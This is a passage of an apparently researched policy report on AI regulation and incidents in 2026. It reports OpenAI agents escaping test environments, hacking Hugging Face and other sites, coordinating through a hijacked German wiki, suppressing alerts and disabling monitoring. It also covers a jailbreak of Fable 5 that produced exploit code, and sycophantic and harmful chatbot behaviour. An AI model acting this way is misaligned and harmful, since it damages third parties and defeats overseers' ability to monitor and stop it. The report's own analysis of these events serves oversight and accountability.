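There are two possible replies. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and although OpenAI meant its test to be isolated, the agents ended up attacking a real company. Second, KQED reported that the test involved a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a more capable one that OpenAI had yet to release. The Commission could argue that the duty to manage the risks of a model on the market still applies when its developer tests it again. If the lawyers are right even about released models, the EU's rules, much like California's,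 are weakest during training and testing, when the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

### Changes in documents and in conduct

These laws have changed what companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new frameworks for regulators, and several developers expanded the ones they had. But over the same period, the promises to pause, which could cost the most money, became weaker.

It is much harder to find a release that one of these laws delayed or stopped. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best opportunity so far for a law to do this, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hurry and its critics could point to a specific clause. The law gave those critics more leverage than they would have had in 2025, since the Midas Project could allege a violation of state law instead of just a broken promise, and OpenAI had to explain publicly why it had complied. But the pressure came from a small watchdog group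 and the press, and the release did not change.

The laws could also change a company's conduct without outsiders knowing, for example if its lawyers tell its engineers to finish a test before a launch. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra may be partly due to these laws. The laws are also recent. By early December, the Commission had held its new powers for only four months, and New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force.

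A company's published safety promises can later be used against it in court. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the company's statements about safety were deceptive. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

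California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. These laws allow a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to reach the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But they also let a judge order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the state wins, these older, general laws may change OpenAI's conduct more than SB 53, which was written for frontier developers.

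On November 18, California's government recommended changing its AI law so that the state could set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and release, and order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also recommends letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature has not yet enacted any of these recommendations. The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 already included two of them, independent checks and a means of shutting models down.

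## Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026, the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two limits on military use of Claude. In June, it took two of the company's AI models off the market by applying export controls, which did not require a new law. The government therefore pushed Anthropic to be less cautious in the first case and more cautious in the second.

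### The dispute with the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon at first saw no security problem in these limits. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

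That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused on February 26, the same week Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

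The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes.

Anthropic stood to lose much more from these measures than the $200 million agreement. It told Lin's court that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

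The revenue figures are Anthropic's own forecasts as a litigant, and on March 26 Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, which had been in effect for less than a month. The government also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had since risen. But even a fraction of the forecast loss would far exceed the fines in the state safety laws, and Anthropic risked that loss by keeping its safety limits.

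### How the courts ruled

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two designations rest on different statutes, as it explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). The courts reached opposite results.

| Government action | Effect | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to federal agencies | Stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors | Stop all business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
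| Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law | Exclude Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | A Washington appeals court upheld it, 2–1, on September 25 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no chance to respond before punishing it. She relied heavily on the government's documents. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage the military.

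The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a security risk covered by the 2018 law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

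The Pentagon has a reasonable interest in avoiding that. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle could cost lives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

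But the two disputed limits were contract terms and gave Anthropic no such control in practice. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already running. The government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could do so, and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and that the government conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

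The risk of refusals is a good reason for the Pentagon to test Claude thoroughly or buy something else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. That risk does not explain why a military contractor should stop using Claude for unrelated work. The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep a power to exclude a supplier, and Lin's ruling removes the much broader punishment.

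In practice, Anthropic is shut out of Pentagon contracts but can work for other agencies, and contractors can use Claude outside their Pentagon work. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described a similar result in April after the first, provisional rulings. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

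### Did the pressure work?

The government did not get Anthropic to drop either limit, but it moved business to companies with fewer objections. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

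Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence against the claim that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. The company risked billions of dollars while the government was pushing it to be less cautious, and it remained at the frontier. It may have expected to gain from refusing, since safety is part of its brand, and employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges did support it in court. But such gains were much less certain than the losses Hegseth had threatened, so a company that cared only about profit would probably have signed.

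The dispute also shows how much a frontier developer's bargaining position depends on its technology. A company with a less useful model might have had to give in. In April, while the Pentagon designation was still in force, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Claude Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. News reports that month said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

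### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic described it in the launch post as "safe for general use". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence of events after the government learned of their report:

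| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence |
| June 12 | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The department allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

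The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it had to shut out everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, and soon after midnight Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that both models were offline.

No transparency law has had a comparable effect on a release. A fine would have come months later, if at all, and Anthropic could have kept selling the model in the meantime. Anthropic objected to the order and complied with it on the same evening, which leaves little doubt that it acted because of the order.

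Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that the order came after a US company approached senior officials. The government did not find the flaw itself, so even its fastest action in these cases depended on outside information.

### What changed during the recall

Anthropic used the 18 days to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tried the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they found both extraordinarily strong.

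If the government's own testers thought the old safeguards were that strong, the recall probably prevented little harm. Anthropic's tests also suggest this, since every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration attack. But all of this comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers can't tell from that what standard their models have to meet.

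The recall also affected how Anthropic plans to release later models. The department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised to let the government test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

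No law obliges Anthropic to keep these promises, but unlike the companies that signed the 2023 commitments, it had just seen the government cut off every customer's access to its best model.

The order may have influenced OpenAI as well. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that on June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI stood to lose early sales, though it called the limit a short-term step. It might have agreed anyway, because an executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary process for government involvement in releases. But the government had shown two weeks earlier what it could do to a competitor, which presumably made it easier for OpenAI to agree.

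### Why lawyers questioned the order

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can impose them on one company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that it does not publish them.

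Lutnick cited two legal grounds in his letter to Anthropic. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

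Mayer Brown, a law firm, saw three main problems:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.
- Anthropic's customers use the models over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software of this kind is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that it lacked the power.
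- The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world.

The firm did accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The doubts are about whether the department used the right law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority.

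Anthropic complied and negotiated. Its best model was offline, so it had good reason to prefer a quick settlement to a long lawsuit, even if the legal case against it was weak. An order can therefore change a model's release even when its legal grounds are doubtful.

### An unpredictable power

The government has not treated similar risks consistently. In February, no federal order stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, despite its universal jailbreaks. In June, the government recalled Fable 5 over what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. Fable 5 was a more capable model, which might justify stricter treatment, but no published rule made that distinction. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

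Kahn reported that some observers suspected the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by saying the order showed he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI for a limited launch, which suggests a wider concern about hacking. But it had forced Anthropic to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

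Such uncertainty can weaken the incentive to be careful. A company gains less from good safeguards if officials may recall its model anyway or punish it later over an unrelated disagreement. It may also become less willing to talk openly about danger. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, argued that Anthropic had invited the order by describing its own product as a munition. Other developers could decide to say less about what their models can do.

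A government still needs some discretion, because it cannot list every dangerous capability in advance and may have only hours to act. Even on the night of the recall, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later circulated its own draft bill in Congress.

A statute alone would not make the power predictable. Hegseth's surviving designation of Anthropic also rests on a statute, and in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. A law on AI releases would protect a careful developer only if it stated what makes a release unsafe, required officials to give the company their evidence, and let a court examine that evidence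 quickly. Without those requirements, officials could use a power meant for removing dangerous models to punish a company for keeping a safeguard they dislike.

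## The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because the government ordered it to. Over the next few months, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed one model and reportedly dropped another, although no court or regulator had told it to. It acted after an accident in July, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers.

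According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

### How the incidents became public

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on July 16. Hugging Face had worked out that an AI system was behind it, but not which model or who was running it, and had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face a day later and admitted its part on July 21. California's safety law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. But investigators were already looking for the culprit when OpenAI came forward, and it may have expected to be identified.

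Another disclosure that week looks more voluntary. According to KQED, OpenAI revealed on July 20 that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

OpenAI was slower to explain what had gone wrong. Within days, security researchers and AI industry executives pressed it for details. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that the company had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. OpenAI published the report on August 26.

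Nine days later, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers and used it as a message board. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the agents made more than 15,000 edits in May and June. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) drew on the same research and two people familiar with the matter.

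More cases followed in September, involving an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) accuse OpenAI of keeping at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They also cite a complaint that the company refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

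It is unclear how much OpenAI knew about the wiki before the researchers did. Koch's group helps AI whistleblowers and has reason to suspect concealment, while Stanciuc writes that the edits went undetected until late August. A legal duty to report would have helped only if OpenAI knew and kept quiet, since it could not have reported something it did not know about.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

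OpenAI had at least three chances to stop the tests before the break-in, according to Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

1. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
2. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
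3. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded part of the research infrastructure, staff opened a security incident. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests. The leaders in charge did not realise how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it wrote "could have", which is a weaker admission.

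OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning models write out as they work. It used them on many of its main training runs and for most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do. That is a fair reason to reduce refusals, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since staff can watch a model without making it less capable.

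*The New York Times* offered a possible explanation on September 29. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI then added no further protections.

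The newspaper saw the messages, so they are better evidence of motive than timing alone. Executives knew about a safety complaint and put the release date ahead of it. We can't tell from the report whether the monitoring these employees wanted would have covered the tests in July, and we have only their word that nothing changed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

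If the account is right, the executives who could have slowed the tests already knew about the concern, so more internal reporting would not have helped unless it also gave them more to lose by ignoring the concern.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made its first changes within days. It stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which ones could safely resume. It also shut down and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. The larger changes came over the next four months:

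| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Outside pressure by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Slowed Astra, which it thought might have Critical cyber capability | Press coverage, demands for details, outside investigators at work |
| August 18 | Announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning and wider monitoring | The same |
| Early September | Began releasing Astra | A subpoena from Alabama; California opening an investigation |
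| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | News of the German wiki; a subpoena from California on September 30 |
| October 23 | Announced that frontier models would train without live internet access | Both state investigations |
| November 18 | Published rules for research, staff use and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage | California's lawsuit, filed two days earlier |

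OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. The two-week pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to sell, so it delayed work on future products as well as research.

The wider monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. On June 27, by contrast, the staff on call had let the test continue.

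This monitoring depends partly on models writing down what they are really doing. Fortune (2026) cited research, including work from Anthropic, that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk. But according to Koch, OpenAI's own safety document for Astra says the model is harder to monitor. OpenAI released it anyway, about four weeks after slowing it down.

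OpenAI may have given up another release altogether. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarizing the *New York Times* report, writes that the company announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. That is a bigger concession than a short delay, but a developer that skips one version can put its improvements into the next, so OpenAI may have lost only weeks of sales.

The September pause is hard to interpret because accounts differ on when it began. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* places the decision on September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. That timing makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later gave the starting date as September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*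 links the pause to a model's escape that day, during which OpenAI's kill switch failed. If the earlier date is right, OpenAI paused training five days before the public knew of a reason to. The evidence for that date comes from OpenAI, which benefits from appearing to have acted first.

OpenAI had said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It has since tried to make the safeguards stronger than a promise to be careful. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI built an offline copy of what models need from the internet and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that under the November rules, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects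 that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

### Did the law push OpenAI to act?

No court or regulator is publicly known to have ordered any of these changes. The first reported subpoena, from Alabama, came in the week of August 24, after OpenAI had slowed Astra, completed its first pause and extended its monitoring. California's came the day before the second pause ended. A subpoena only compels a company to hand over information, so OpenAI could have answered both and continued training.

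But legal pressure can begin well before a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. The agreement required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The European Commission also gained its power to fine AI developers on August 2, while OpenAI was still deciding what to do. OpenAI's executives therefore had legal reasons to look careful in August, even without an order.

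OpenAI's own safety framework was another source of pressure. In late July, Nolan (2026) reported that several experts thought the models behind the break-in had reached the Critical level, at which the framework required a halt to development. Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, said this was the plain reading, but admitted that the wording left room for dispute because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question. Two weeks later, it decided that Astra, a different model, might be Critical, and slowed work on it. The experts' criticism may have made it harder for OpenAI to reach a more convenient conclusion.

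Still, OpenAI's changes correspond more closely to its accidents than to any statute. It extended monitoring to its hacking tests, which it had not monitored before. A model got onto the internet, so OpenAI moved training offline. The kill switch failed in September, and by November the company had a faster way to halt a job. No state law in force required any of these changes.

Anthropic was subject to the same Californian and European laws as OpenAI, and Axios reports that it too disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Yet in August it did not follow OpenAI's pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. If the law had been the main reason for OpenAI's pause, Anthropic would probably have paused too. The comparison is imperfect because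 Anthropic had no incident as large or as public to answer for, and its guardrails may really have been better.

### Can publicity do the work of a law?

These months may show that an incident and the attention it brings can lead a frontier developer to make real sacrifices without a new law. OpenAI's first pause supports this reading. So do the monitoring and the ban on live internet access in frontier training, which outlasted the pause and were still in place in early December. A regulator would probably have taken longer than four weeks to write such rules, and might not have known which ones to write.

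The other reading is that publicity works only after someone has been harmed, and only while people are paying attention. The events before July 16 support the first part. OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules in May and June, and in early July it repaired the damage and restarted the tests. It began to slow down once another company had been attacked and the attack was public. The harm and the publicity came in the same week, so we can't tell which mattered more.

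The September escape only slightly helps to separate them. OpenAI has reported no attack on another company in that case and, if its dates are right, it paused before the news came out, which may suggest it had become more cautious in private as well. But journalists and at least two state attorneys general were already investigating the company and a leak was likely, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside scrutiny.

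For the same reason, nobody has yet been able to test whether the changes depend on public attention. New incidents, staff disclosures or legal steps have kept OpenAI in the news since July. The changes would be more convincing if the company kept paying for the extra monitoring through a year when it got little news coverage and a rival had the better model. There is already some reason for doubt, because both pauses lasted two weeks or less, and OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers, reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), may discourage others from raising problems.

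Publicity also depends on the victim. Hugging Face had software that spotted the intrusion and specialists who could investigate it, and its managers chose to make it public. The German wiki received thousands of edits over two months, but the episode stayed out of the news until September. If the agents had attacked only targets like the wiki, OpenAI might have had no reason to pause in August.

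### California's lawsuit

California's November 16 suit names OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and the public benefit corporation it controls. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive statements about safety, ignored warning signs and failed to monitor its experiments adequately. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The late-May sighting and the emails from staff could make it harder for OpenAI to call the attack a surprise, because they suggest it knew about the danger. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the *New York Times* story would be "Exhibit One" in any suit over such harms.

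The penalties may be small. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately for each customer. The state may struggle to recover profits, since it would have to show what OpenAI earned from testing a research model it never sold.

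A court order could matter more, because OpenAI chose its present safeguards and can remove them. If a judge made them binding, OpenAI would have to keep them even after press coverage faded. The lawsuit doesn't explain why OpenAI adopted the safeguards, since they were already in place when it began.

The suit could also make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including its admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude it is safer to publish less, at least where no law requires them to disclose such failures. An order against OpenAI also would not bind its competitors, so OpenAI would have to keep paying for monitoring and isolation while Anthropic, Google and xAI could choose how much of either to pay for.

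## Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

Dozens of families and several states are suing AI companies over harm to chatbot users. Liability is meant to make companies prevent such harm before anyone goes to court, but it works only if they expect to have to pay. If a safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $30 million of harm, a company that cares only about money will install it once it expects to pay for more than a third of that harm. No official has to write a safety standard or approve a release, which is partly why Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability to early rules.

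### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually full account of how a company made a release decision it later regretted.

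OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the effect of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, though none of the tests that counted towards the decision measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

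OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No court or regulator was involved. The reversal also cost OpenAI little, because the older version was ready and no customers lost access during the switch. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

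Competition for customers did not help here, since the main argument for releasing the worse model was that users liked it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone who got bad advice that weekend would have had no grounds to sue unless the advice led to an injury.

### What a claimant has to prove

American claimants mostly sue for negligence or strict product liability. In a negligence claim, they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a strict liability claim, they must show that the product was defective, for example in its design or warnings, but they don't have to show that the company was careless. Both claims also require proof that the failure or defect caused the harm.

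A defect is harder to show in a chatbot than in a brake. A chatbot's behaviour comes from training that nobody fully understands, it varies between conversations, and the company may have replaced the model long before a trial. Claimants therefore often point to a safer design that the company could have used. The GPT-4o episode is a rare case in which OpenAI showed that such a design existed by going back to it.

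Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment, not a product. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, made this argument after Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. This was an early ruling by a single trial judge, so other courts can disagree.

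Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose that 100 people in some group would harm themselves in a year anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 120. For any one of the 120, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is one in six. A civil claimant has to show that the chatbot more likely than not made the difference, so on these figures alone every family would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 20 extra cases. Chat logs can make a claim winnable because they record what the chatbot told that particular person.

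### Raine and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son and that OpenAI had a safer design available. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm.

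The parents also allege that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week in 2024 so that it could launch a day before a Google event. If internal documents bear this out, they would be direct evidence that a frontier developer put a release date ahead of safety. So far it is only an allegation. (The sycophantic update played no part in Adam's death, which came two weeks before it.)

OpenAI denies that it caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both points could be true without settling the case, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the same conversation.

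More suits followed:

| Claimant | Allegation | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her | Grouped the case with Raine and others |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT contributed to his suicide | Refused to halt the case while the state cases proceed |
| A woman suing anonymously | ChatGPT fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her, and he used it to harass her | Ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked for about three weeks |

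MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had grouped 12 cases and put them on hold until they had a trial judge. Daily Journal (2026) reported that the federal judge in the Soelberg case doubted that the state cases would resolve every issue in his own case. Neither decision addresses whether ChatGPT caused a death.

The harassment case is different because the court acted before any further harm. The woman told the court she was in immediate danger, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But she could name the user who threatened her, and OpenAI had already suspended his account. A court could hardly act this early to protect people who don't yet know that a model will harm them.

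### The states sue

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and misled users about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged people to hurt themselves or others.

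OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system is perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. But these suits are mostly about the few who use it for hours, and an average gives little information about them.

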